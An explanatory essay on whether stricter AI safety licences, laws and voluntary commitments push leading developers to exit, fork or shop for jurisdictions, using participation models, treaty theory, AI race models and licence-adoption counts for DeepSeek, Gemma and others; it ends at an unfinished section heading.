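# Stricter AI safety terms and the defection of leading developers

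## What counts as a developer defecting from safety terms?

Safety terms are conditions meant to limit the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. They can come from a licence, a law or a company's own public commitment. Developers can often take their work elsewhere, so a common objection to strict terms is that they drive developers away, starting with those whose models are most capable. In this debate, "defection" means escaping the terms, and the word covers very different kinds of behaviour.

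In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama AI model, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, in the European Union. A spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. Meta later wrote the refusal into its terms. The Llama 4 use policy, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts, denies rights in the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU and to companies with their principal place of business there.

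Now take a hobbyist who downloads a model that its makers trained to refuse dangerous requests, alters it until it stops refusing, and republishes the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and March 2026. They came from at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom published only one. (An AI classifier did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy by hand, so the counts are rough.)

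Either case could be counted as a developer escaping safety terms. Whether it should be depends on who the developers are, what bound them, and why they acted.

### Who makes models and who changes them

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Producing good weights from scratch is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that. The leading developers are the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability available at a given time.

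Some developers keep their weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface. They can monitor customers, cut them off, and fix a fault for everyone at once. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the "open-weight" model and run it on their own machines. The developer has none of these controls over downloaded copies. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall every copy.

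Changing a model costs far less than making one. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal drafts or text in a minority language. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's refusals. People also compress a model so that it fits on a laptop ("quantisation") or merge two models into one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives a workable rule for all these cases, which is that a model is derived from another if it reuses that model's weights, but not if it reuses only the design or the code.

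A model lineage consists of a base model and everything derived from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these lineages across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, eighteen models were derived directly from Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM. Five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen had further derivatives, yet the lineage grew to 146 derived models over five generations, many of them contributed by outside developers. IBM chose the terms for the original model, but whether those terms reach the fifth generation depends on a chain of people IBM may not know.

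### Where safety terms come from

A licence is the permission that a model's owner gives to others, with conditions attached. Behavioural-use licences forbid listed harmful uses; the best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. Meta's own Llama 3.2 licence does something similar by requiring users to follow a separate use policy. The prohibited uses in Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* begin with breaking the law and violating other people's rights, and according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electric company may not use Llama to run a city's power grid. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use. They made up more than 60% of the licences that Laufer and colleagues found declared on Hugging Face, so a large share of open-weight models come with hardly any licence-based safety terms for developers to escape.

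The model's owner enforces the licence by suing, withdrawing permission to use the model, or asking a hosting site to remove copies. The owner must first know about the breach, and Meta says it cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models. A licence also binds only downstream users, so the company that wrote it can still release its next model on looser terms.

Laws bind the developer directly, and regulators and courts enforce them. The EU's AI Act is the main example. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to follow only in August 2026, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Laws also differ in whom they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with the EU's Act and with companies' voluntary frameworks, and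 found continuing disagreement about definitions and scope. One law can therefore cover a developer that another does not, even if the developer hasn't moved or changed anything.

Voluntary commitments are promises that a company makes about its own conduct. The most important are frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Companies enforce these commitments themselves. Critics, customers and employees can embarrass a company that breaks a promise, but they usually cannot force it to keep one, and the company can rewrite its framework. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

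### Leaving, complaining and ignoring

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that people in an organisation that is getting worse for them have two basic responses. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them try voice for longer before leaving. Hirschman was writing about customers, citizens and members of organisations, but a developer facing stricter terms is in much the same position.

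An AI developer exits when it withdraws from a market, a commitment or a body because of its terms. Meta's refusal to license multimodal Llama to European companies is an exit from a market, whatever the reason for it.

Forking means continuing development from a copy of a model outside the original terms. It fits Hirschman's scheme awkwardly, because a customer who leaves a company normally stops getting its product, whereas someone who forks an open-weight model keeps the model. Not every altered copy is a fork in this sense. A permissive licence may allow a hobbyist to remove a model's refusals, which strips out a technical safeguard without breaking any licence condition.

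Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to locate, or where to train or release models, based on how lenient the rules are. It can overlap with exit, but a company can also leave a market without moving any employees, or move its headquarters and keep selling to the same customers.

Lobbying is what Hirschman called voice, and it should be counted separately from defection. A company that campaigns against a bill is still subject to whatever passes. If the campaign succeeds, the terms loosen for every developer, including those that never objected. That may well damage safety more than one company's departure would, but it is a different failure. A company that says it will leave unless the rules change is harder to classify. Hirschman argued that the possibility of exit gives voice its force, so one should expect such statements whether or not a company intends to leave.

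A developer can also defect, in the broad sense, by staying under the terms in name and ignoring them in practice. Unlike the open routes, this quiet non-compliance involves no announcement, relocation or rival version, so a tally of departures will miss it. The tally will be most misleading where the enforcer can see very little of what developers do, as with the owner of a downloadable model. Softer terms might bring back a company that left because the terms were too burdensome, whereas the remedy for cheating is inspection.

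### Four tests for a claim of defection

The claim that strict safety terms drive away the best developers combines several claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

1. Tightening: did the safety terms become stricter?
2. Departure: did a developer leave?
3. Cause: did the developer leave because of the safety terms?
4. Capability: were the developers who left more capable than those who stayed?

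Tightening can be hard to identify because terms change in several directions at once. Up to Llama 3, Meta's licence barred people from using the model's output to train other AI models. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allows this if they credit Llama. That change loosened a commercial term and doesn't show whether the safety terms changed. Timing also complicates the question, since a developer that pulled out of Europe in 2024 because of the AI Act would have been reacting to duties that did not yet apply. This is possible because companies plan ahead, but the evidence would then have to show what rules the company expected.

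A threat to leave becomes a departure only when the developer acts on it. Meta's July 2024 statement was only an announcement until Meta added clauses to its later use policies that put it into effect. Even then, the departure was partial. According to Meta's own guidance, a company headquartered outside the EU may build a product on multimodal Llama, have staff in its EU office do the work, and sell the product to Europeans. European developers lost out much more than European end users did. Withholding a model also doesn't always exempt it from the law. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

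Cause is where most of the confusion lies. Euronews (2026) lists three reasons that people commonly give for late AI releases in Europe: the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and data protection law. The first is a competition law and the last protects privacy. Only the AI Act sets safety terms in the sense used here. GovAI looked at 375 releases by four large American companies and concluded that data protection was the main regulatory cause of delayed or missing European releases, with no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. (GovAI's researchers inferred the causes from public sources, and the data end before the Act's duties for general-purpose models became enforceable, so the finding could still change.)

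Sometimes a developer withdraws a model because of another government's rule. When Anthropic, a leading American developer, halted access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, the headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called it a "wake-up call". GovAI traces the withdrawal to American export controls, so Anthropic was obeying a rule at home, not responding to European regulation.

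Licences also contain terms unrelated to safety. Llama's licence, for example, requires developers to display "Built with Llama" on products that contain the model. A start-up that switches to another base model because it dislikes this label is not defecting from safety terms.

Neither Meta's European decision nor the hobbyist's altered model counts as defection, for different reasons. Meta did partly withdraw, and in 2024 it could fairly be called a leading developer. But privacy law is a more likely cause than any safety rule, since GovAI found that image, audio and video features faced higher barriers than text. The hobbyist's motive is clear enough, because the hobbyist specifically removed the model's refusals. But nobody had tightened any safety terms, and a person altering a downloaded model at home is not a leading developer.

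### Why capability matters most

Suppose ten companies accept a set of safety terms and the one with the strongest model later leaves. If the danger in question comes only from models that strong, the terms no longer cover any of it, even though 90 per cent of the companies still comply. The risks that Bengio and colleagues concentrate on are of this kind, since they arise at the frontier of what AI can do. If one of the weaker companies had left instead, the compliance rate would be the same but little coverage would be lost. Counting departures is therefore not enough to determine whether strict terms backfire. We also need to know which companies have the strongest incentive to leave.

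A weakness of the capability test is that someone can fork an open-weight model and get its abilities with little skill or money. How much this matters depends on how close open-weight models are to the frontier. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the usual gap at only several months. On those figures, an ability that makes a closed model dangerous today could be in a downloadable one within a year, even if safety terms bound every leading developer of closed models.

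For now, most of the altered models are far from that. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary laptop, make up 41% of the entries that 10a Labs catalogued. A hobbyist can take only models that someone else has already published outside the terms, while a leading developer that leaves also takes its future models outside them.

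## Why might the most capable developers leave first, or last?

The most capable developers might leave first because strict terms may cost them the most, as they have the most valuable models to hold back and the best offers from elsewhere. But they might leave last, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one and has more customers and a bigger reputation to lose. Some simple algebra helps to show what the disagreement depends on.

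### A model of who stays

Write k for a developer's capability and s for the strictness of the terms. Suppose the developer stays under the terms as long as

m·k ≥ F·s + d·s·k^a

The left side is what the developer gains by taking part, such as sales in a regulated market or the trust of customers, and m is that gain per unit of capability. The right side is what the terms cost the developer. F is the fixed cost of the lawyers, auditors and paperwork that any developer needs to comply, however good its models are. The other part, d, is the cost of delayed releases and forgone uses, which grows with capability at a rate set by the exponent a. A developer with twice the capability loses twice as much from delay if a is 1, and four times as much if a is 2.

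The model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities. To keep the arithmetic easy, the example uses m = 10, F = 4 and d = 1, with three developers whose capabilities are 1, 5 and 9. The last column of the table multiplies strictness by the total capability of the developers who stay, as a rough measure of how much the terms achieve.

| Exponent a | Strictness s | Developers who stay | Capability covered | Strictness × capability covered |
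|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1, 5 and 9 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 and 5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 5 and 9 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 and 9 | 14 | 42 |

With a = 2 and s = 1, the strongest developer gains 90 and loses 85, so it stays by a small margin. At s = 1.2 its losses reach 102 and it leaves. By s = 2 the middle developer has left too, and the weakest exactly breaks even. Doubling the strictness from 1 to 2 reduces what the terms achieve from 15 to 2.

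With a = 1, all three developers stay at strictness s = 2. The weakest is the first to leave, because at s = 3 it would lose 15 by staying and gain only 10. The terms achieve more at s = 3 without it than at s = 2 with it, because they are 50% stricter and still cover 14 of the 15 units of capability.

Rearranging the inequality shows that a developer leaves once strictness exceeds m·k / (F + d·k^a), its breaking point. When a = 1, the breaking point rises with capability whatever the other numbers are, so the least capable developer leaves first. When a = 2, it rises and then falls, and with these numbers it peaks at a capability of 2. A start-up with a capability of 0.5 would leave at a strictness of about 1.18, almost as early as the leader. So small companies that complain about compliance costs and large ones that threaten to leave could both be sincere.

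Costs also have to grow substantially faster than benefits before the strongest of these three developers is the first to leave. The exponent has to pass about 1.7 because the fixed cost weighs so heavily on the weakest.

### What could push the strongest out

Any term that applies only above some level of capability makes the burden of compliance rise more steeply with capability. If a law requires testing only for the most capable models, the strongest developers have to do all of it. This is awkward for regulators, because the terms that best target frontier risks fall entirely on the developers whose departure would matter most.

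Taxes can have a similar effect. *Tax Reform, Delocation and Heterogeneous Firms* (Baldwin and Okubo, 2009) models a large country and a small one, with companies that differ in efficiency. In the model, the biggest companies are the most likely to relocate in response to high taxes. If the tax rises less steeply with company size, the government can collect more revenue without causing any company to move. In the participation model, this is a way of lowering a.

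Baldwin and Okubo (2014), in *Tax Competition with Heterogeneous Firms*, found that cheaper trade makes countries compete harder and drives tax rates down. Competition might weaken AI safety terms in the same way, since a developer can sell access to a model across a border at almost no extra cost. But the comparison is weaker for a safety law that covers every model sold in a country, because a developer can't escape it by moving, as it could escape a tax on where it produces.

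Good alternatives also make leaving more attractive. The inequality assumes that leaving is worth nothing, so whatever a developer could earn outside the terms must be subtracted from its gain from staying. At a = 2 and s = 1, the strongest developer has a surplus of 5. An outside offer worth 6 would draw it away even if the terms had not changed, though an observer might blame them.

People disagree about how good the alternatives are. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper objects that China, the rival people usually have in mind, has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments and content reviews before release. This is a fair reply to the claim that strict Western terms hand the lead to an unregulated China, but it is weaker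 against a company considering the United States or Dubai, which also come up in industry testimony as friendlier places.

Finally, competition can make delay more damaging. A three-month wait for a safety review may change little for a developer far behind the frontier, but a developer that leads by three months could lose its lead. This is the most common argument that a is high. However, the damage depends on the gap between rivals, which the simple model leaves out. A developer with a three-year lead could wait three months for the review and still be well ahead.

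### What could keep them in

The fixed costs of compliance favour large developers. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a compliance team, whereas a start-up might fail because of the expense. AI may reduce these costs. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that future systems could plausibly do many compliance tasks cheaply and autonomously.

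That would help weak developers far more than strong ones. If F falls to zero in the a = 2 example, the weakest developer's breaking point rises from 2 to 10, while the strongest's rises only from 1.06 to 1.11. Paperwork is not the strongest developer's main problem, so to keep it in, automation would also have to shorten the delays, for instance by making safety tests faster.

Rich markets attract large companies too. Baldwin and Okubo found in an earlier model (*Heterogeneous Firms, Agglomeration and Economic Geography*, 2005) that moving to the larger region appeals most to the most productive companies. These companies sell the most, so they save the most on trade costs by being close to customers. Baldwin and Okubo's work therefore offers an argument for each prediction, since large companies have the most to gain from a big market and the most to save by leaving a highly taxed one.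 The outcome depends on how steeply the burden rises with size.

Customers may also pay for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model provider sells access to companies that bear costs when the model is unsafe and will therefore pay more for a safer one. The provider invests in safety to charge higher fees, and competition among its customers generally increases that investment. (The analysis assumes that the customers are all alike, which may not hold, according to its conclusion.) A provider with many customers earns the higher fee from each of them, which is a reason to expect leading developers to value a reputation for safety. But this only explains why a developer would accept the level of safety that its customers want. If the danger falls mainly on non-customers, the developer has no market incentive to accept anything stricter.

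One developer's carelessness can hurt the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares this risk to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. An AI accident on that scale could destroy public trust in the whole industry, so compulsory insurance for every frontier company might raise their profits. If insurance were voluntary, each company would prefer to let the others pay to protect the industry's reputation.

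If this is right, the value of taking part depends on who else stays, whereas the participation model treats it as constant. One exit could then lead to others. In the a = 2 example at a strictness of 1.2, the strongest developer has left and the other two remain. If its departure made the terms less valuable to them, so that m fell from 10 to below about 7, the middle developer would leave too.

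Leading developers may even welcome strict terms if their rivals suffer more from them. An expensive licensing requirement, for example, can protect a company that already has a licence. This is one reason people worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about what capture would look like in AI and found that industry already had extensive influence over the American debate. If a strong developer stays under terms it helped to write, we can therefore infer little about how it would respond to terms that hurt it.

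### Deep treaties and broad ones

Political scientists and economists have worried for decades about states leaving treaties. No one can force a state to sign a treaty, and a state that has signed can usually withdraw. A company considering a voluntary safety commitment is in a similar position.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what a treaty can achieve when no outside authority enforces it. Countries can free-ride, because one that stays out still breathes the cleaner air that the members pay for. In one of Barrett's two models, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another, and the treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving. In the other, countries interact indefinitely and can punish cheats, but only with punishments that they would not later prefer to negotiate away. In both models,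 treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

This result assumes that outsiders get the benefit for free. That assumption applies quite well to AI, where a developer outside the terms also benefits if its rivals prevent a disaster. The "many countries" part applies less well, because only a handful of companies can build leading models.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suspected that states mostly comply with their treaties because the treaties are easy to keep. Other scholars had seen that states comply even though enforcement is weak, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper compares the states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. For example, SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the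 Soviet Union, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

They called the missing variable depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent, which requires a threat to retaliate forever. Beyond this point no threat is large enough, because the temptation to cheat grows faster with depth than the treaty's benefits do. This resembles the participation model with a high exponent, except that the cost grows faster than the benefit as the terms get deeper rather than as the members get stronger.

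This leads to the supposed trade-off between depth and participation, in which a treaty can require a lot of a few members or a little of many. Downs and colleagues were more cautious about it than people who cite them tend to be, and wrote "We do not know" about whether states really have to choose. They suggested that excluding states likely to defect might let the remaining members set and enforce a higher standard, and that this could explain why many deep regimes are small.

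The main objection came from *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013), a study of more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect, and treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that policymakers don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join. They also cited a formal model by Gilligan (2004), in which the trade-off appears only if every member must adopt the same policy, rather than committing to different levels.

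It is hard to know how far to trust the result. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, so their sample could be skewed toward easier problems. They also counted every ratification equally, and the same method applied to an AI treaty would give the loss of a leading developer no more weight than any other.

The same problem affects the case for broad agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that loose agreements with many members can leave everyone better off than tight agreements with few, even though the loose ones don't last as long. But it is about shared goods such as a stable climate, where small efforts by many countries add up. If only the most capable AI models are dangerous, a narrow agreement could work well as long as it includes the strongest developers.

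Stricter terms do nothing to bring in developers that are outside the agreement. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, made this point about the Kyoto Protocol. Barrett thought its emission limits were too generous, but argued that stricter limits alone would not have helped, because a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, perhaps with measures such as trade restrictions.

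### Racing with and without a lead

The best-known formal model of AI competition supports both predictions, depending on how close the competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

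The teams also differ from a single cautious developer in that they mind losing, and "enmity" measures how much they mind. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30 per cent chance of success. If it accepts defeat, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success. The runner-up values the leader's success half as much as its own, so accepting defeat is worth 0.3 to it, slightly more than overtaking. If the enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is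 70 per cent.

A strong developer is therefore safest when it has a comfortable lead and dangerous when a rival is close behind. The absolute level of capability doesn't matter in this version. When teams know only their own capability, more capable teams choose more safety.

Surprisingly, more information raises the probability of disaster in the model. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the probability is one half if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and two thirds if everybody knows every team's capability. For five teams, the figures are 80 per cent and about 83 per cent.

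These results depend on three strong assumptions: only the winner matters, each additional bit of safety slows a team by the same amount, and each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. The last is the most questionable, because real companies release models every few months, watch each other and change their plans.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can each race, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy, the less capable company always races to catch up. The more capable one may race for a while, but then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up.

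Whether this strategy is stable depends on how high the risk is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard, and derive two cutoffs for it:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing in the simplest class of strategies, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

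Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

In one of their examples the effective hazard is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. A company with a small lead considers slowing down. If its rival will also slow down after catching up, the pause leads to permanent safety and is worth it. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down yields 0.3396 per unit of initial profit and racing yields 0.3448, so the leader races for an advantage of about 1.5 per cent. The leader's capability and the danger are the same in both cases, so its choice depends only on what it expects its rival to do.

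This also changes the effect of information about rivals. In the intermediate range, if the maximum hazard stays below the upper cutoff, companies can sustain pacing only when the delay between developing a model and deploying it is short enough. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger secret lead before its rival can react. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability is dangerous because the teams in their model could respond only by cutting their own safety. Companies that meet repeatedly can use that knowledge to catch cheating, so transparency helps. Repeated interaction seems closer to the present industry, though Fudenberg and Koh model only two companies, both of which understand the risk perfectly. A leader that thinks the danger is exaggerated would behave as if it were in the low-risk range, whatever the true hazard.

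### Comply, evade or withdraw

Neither race model includes a government. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a three-step game between governments and companies. A government first regulates what happens within its own borders, since that is easiest to enforce. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rules by moving an activity to a more lenient country while hoping to still serve customers in the original one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to cover conduct abroad.

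Google Books is their example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright law's fair-use defence, and offered the service in Europe without facing European liability for the scanning. The CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of a government responding to evasion. A court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, so Congress passed the Act, which covers data held by American companies anywhere in the world.

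Lancieri and colleagues call evasion "relatively rare", even though digital services are easy to supply from a distance. One reason is that companies anticipate the government's response. A company gains nothing by moving its training runs abroad if the law still applies to them. The EU's AI Act already applies to providers outside Europe when their systems affect the EU market.

Regulators are in a weaker position when governments compete for companies. A company that moves can bring its new host jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules lax. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland's low taxes and light regulation within the EU as an example. Companies can also choose the standards body that suits them. But making a separate product for every country is expensive, so a company that depends on scale may prefer to follow the strictest rules everywhere, as Apple did when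 it put USB-C ports on iPhones worldwide after an EU mandate. If the rules diverge too far, it may abandon a market instead. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented national rules with occasional bursts of cooperation.

The game's two main assumptions are that a more lenient country exists and that companies weigh the cost of compliance against the cost of evasion, including the risk that the government will close the loophole. Both are reasonable, but the game has few quantities, and compliance, evasion, withdrawal and a mixture of them are all possible outcomes, so it fits almost any behaviour. Lancieri and colleagues mention Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold AI models from Europe as pressure on regulators, but the game can't be used to distinguish a reaction to safety rules from a reaction to privacy or competition law.

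The game also has no variable for capability. Extending its reasoning suggests that evasion should be most common among the weakest actors, because a government can seize or fine much less from an anonymous person who uploads altered models than from a leading developer with offices, revenue and staff in the country. But a leading developer also has lawyers to find loopholes and investment to offer a lenient host country, and the game does not show whether these advantages outweigh its greater exposure to penalties.

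## Have leading open-weight developers dropped licences that restrict harmful use?

Licences offer a mild test of these theories, because a developer can drop a clause from its next release without moving abroad or giving up a market. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, dropped its list of forbidden uses in 2025, and Google dropped the list for its open-weight Gemma models in 2026. But Meta kept its list for Llama, and most of the clauses that other developers added or removed are about money. One of the strongest Chinese models came out in August 2026 with a new security condition.

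### How a behavioural-use licence works

DeepSeek's (2023) licence for its early models is typical. An attachment lists eleven forbidden uses, including any military use, harassment, and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes the model on, altered or not, must include the same restrictions in their own licence as an enforceable provision and tell the next user about them, but can choose the other terms.

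The duty also covers distillation, which means training a different model on DeepSeek's output so that it performs similarly. The licence treats the new model as a derivative, so the eleven restrictions apply to it too. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the Gemma models released before April 2026, have nearly the same rule.

If a user breaks the Gemma terms, Google may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of the model. Google can also sue in California, while disputes under DeepSeek's licence go to the courts of its home city. Both companies reserve the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although it is hard to see how they could restrict a copy on an offline computer.

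It is unclear how far courts would enforce these restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that copyright normally requires a human author, so courts may decide that nobody owns the copyright in a set of weights. The developer could argue instead that the user agreed to a contract, but American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The developer's position is weaker still if it releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate list of forbidden uses, because Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights without those restrictions.

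### What the adoption figures show

The idea of these licences dates from 2018, but it spread only after two popular models adopted it in 2022. These were the image generator Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the BigScience research project. BLOOM's licence forbids, among other uses, predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted the licences on Hugging Face in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* and found rapid growth. Some of the same researchers repeated the count a year later in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

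| Date | Models counted | With behavioural-use terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | All with a declared licence | 1% (209) |
| January 2023 | All with a declared licence | 10% (4,035) |
| January 2024 | All with a declared licence (174,163) | 24.0% (41,700), not counting Llama 2 |
| 2025 | All with a declared licence (almost 650,000) | 12.1% |
| January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded | 21.2% (106) |

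The share of models under behavioural-use licences seems to have halved between January 2024 and 2025. Both figures are shares of models with a declared licence. The 2025 paper also mentions a total of 1.7 million models, but that can't be the denominator, because the paper's 61.5% share for open-source licences would then exceed the number of models with any licence. The counts differ slightly in what they cover, because the earlier one lists Llama 2 separately and the later paper includes every behavioural-use licence. Adding the 3,566 models under Llama 2's licence raises the 2024 figure to 26.0%, which makes the fall slightly larger.

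The number of models whose licences have behavioural-use terms rose from about 45,000 to about 78,000, but their share fell because the total number of licensed models nearly quadrupled. Roughly 7% of the models added between the two counts had such terms.

Behavioural-use licences lost about 14 percentage points, and most of that share went to licences that the 2025 count classed as neither behavioural-use nor open-source. Open-source licences gained at most 6 points, because Apache and MIT together already had 55.6% in January 2024 and the 61.5% in 2025 also includes two smaller families of open-source licences. If some of the licences in neither group are custom ones with their own lists of forbidden uses, the real fall in licences that restrict use was smaller.

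These counts also give a hobbyist's upload the same weight as a company's flagship model. In January 2024, RAIL licences were the second most common type of licence by number of models but only fourth by downloads. Image generators were then the most common type of model under behavioural-use licences, because so many people had published their own versions of Stable Diffusion. The share could therefore have fallen because language models multiplied faster than image models, without any leading developer dropping such a licence.

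The 21.2% for January 2026 covers only 500 very popular models, so it does not show a recovery. It also depends on whether Qwen's usage policy is counted. Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, makes up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the models' documentation refers to it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Counting it would raise the figure to 40.4%. Permissive licences, including Qwen's, covered 61.4% of the 500.

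To find out what leading developers did, one has to look at their licences individually.

### DeepSeek and Gemma

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. By the company's own account, R1 was as good as OpenAI's o1, which would put DeepSeek at or near the frontier. R1 came with the permissive MIT licence and none of the eleven restrictions. DeepSeek (2025) gave "clear open access" as the reason and told developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!"

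DeepSeek's old licence had already allowed people to distil and sell its models, provided they passed on the restrictions. DeepSeek also began to let developers train models on the output of its paid service, which is a commercial concession.

Two months later the company updated V3, the model underlying R1, and moved it to the MIT licence too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company made no announcement and that the file that normally describes a release was empty. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4* that the V4 models of April 2026 still use the standard MIT licence and that the larger one was probably the biggest open-weight model then available.

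Of all the developers, DeepSeek comes closest to fitting the prediction that the strongest will abandon safety terms. But nobody had tightened the terms it dropped. DeepSeek wrote them itself in 2023, and they bound only its users.

Google's change was more public. Its post *Gemma 4* (2026) announced on 2 April that the new models would be the first in the family under Apache 2.0, and promised developers autonomy, control and clarity "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Google's main launch post, also titled *Gemma 4*, presented the release as a response to what innovators had asked for. Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* quotes an Ars Technica report that Google had acknowledged developers' frustration with AI licensing.

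None of these statements mentions a prohibited use that developers wanted. A company's lawyer might object to other parts of the old terms, such as the duty to pass on the restrictions and the claim over models trained on Gemma's output. The terms also incorporated a list of prohibited uses that Google keeps on a separate web page, without specifying a dated version. A cautious business might have worried that Google would add to the list after the business had built a product.

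Google still restricts harmful uses of Gemma 4 when it runs the model itself. According to a reply in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who use the model through Google's API must still follow the Prohibited Use Policy. Google dropped the restrictions only for downloads, where they were hardest to enforce.

Google is a leading developer, but the Gemma models from which it dropped safety terms were some way behind its best. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, and Google's leading models, called Gemini, are closed.

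### Llama and OpenAI's open-weight models

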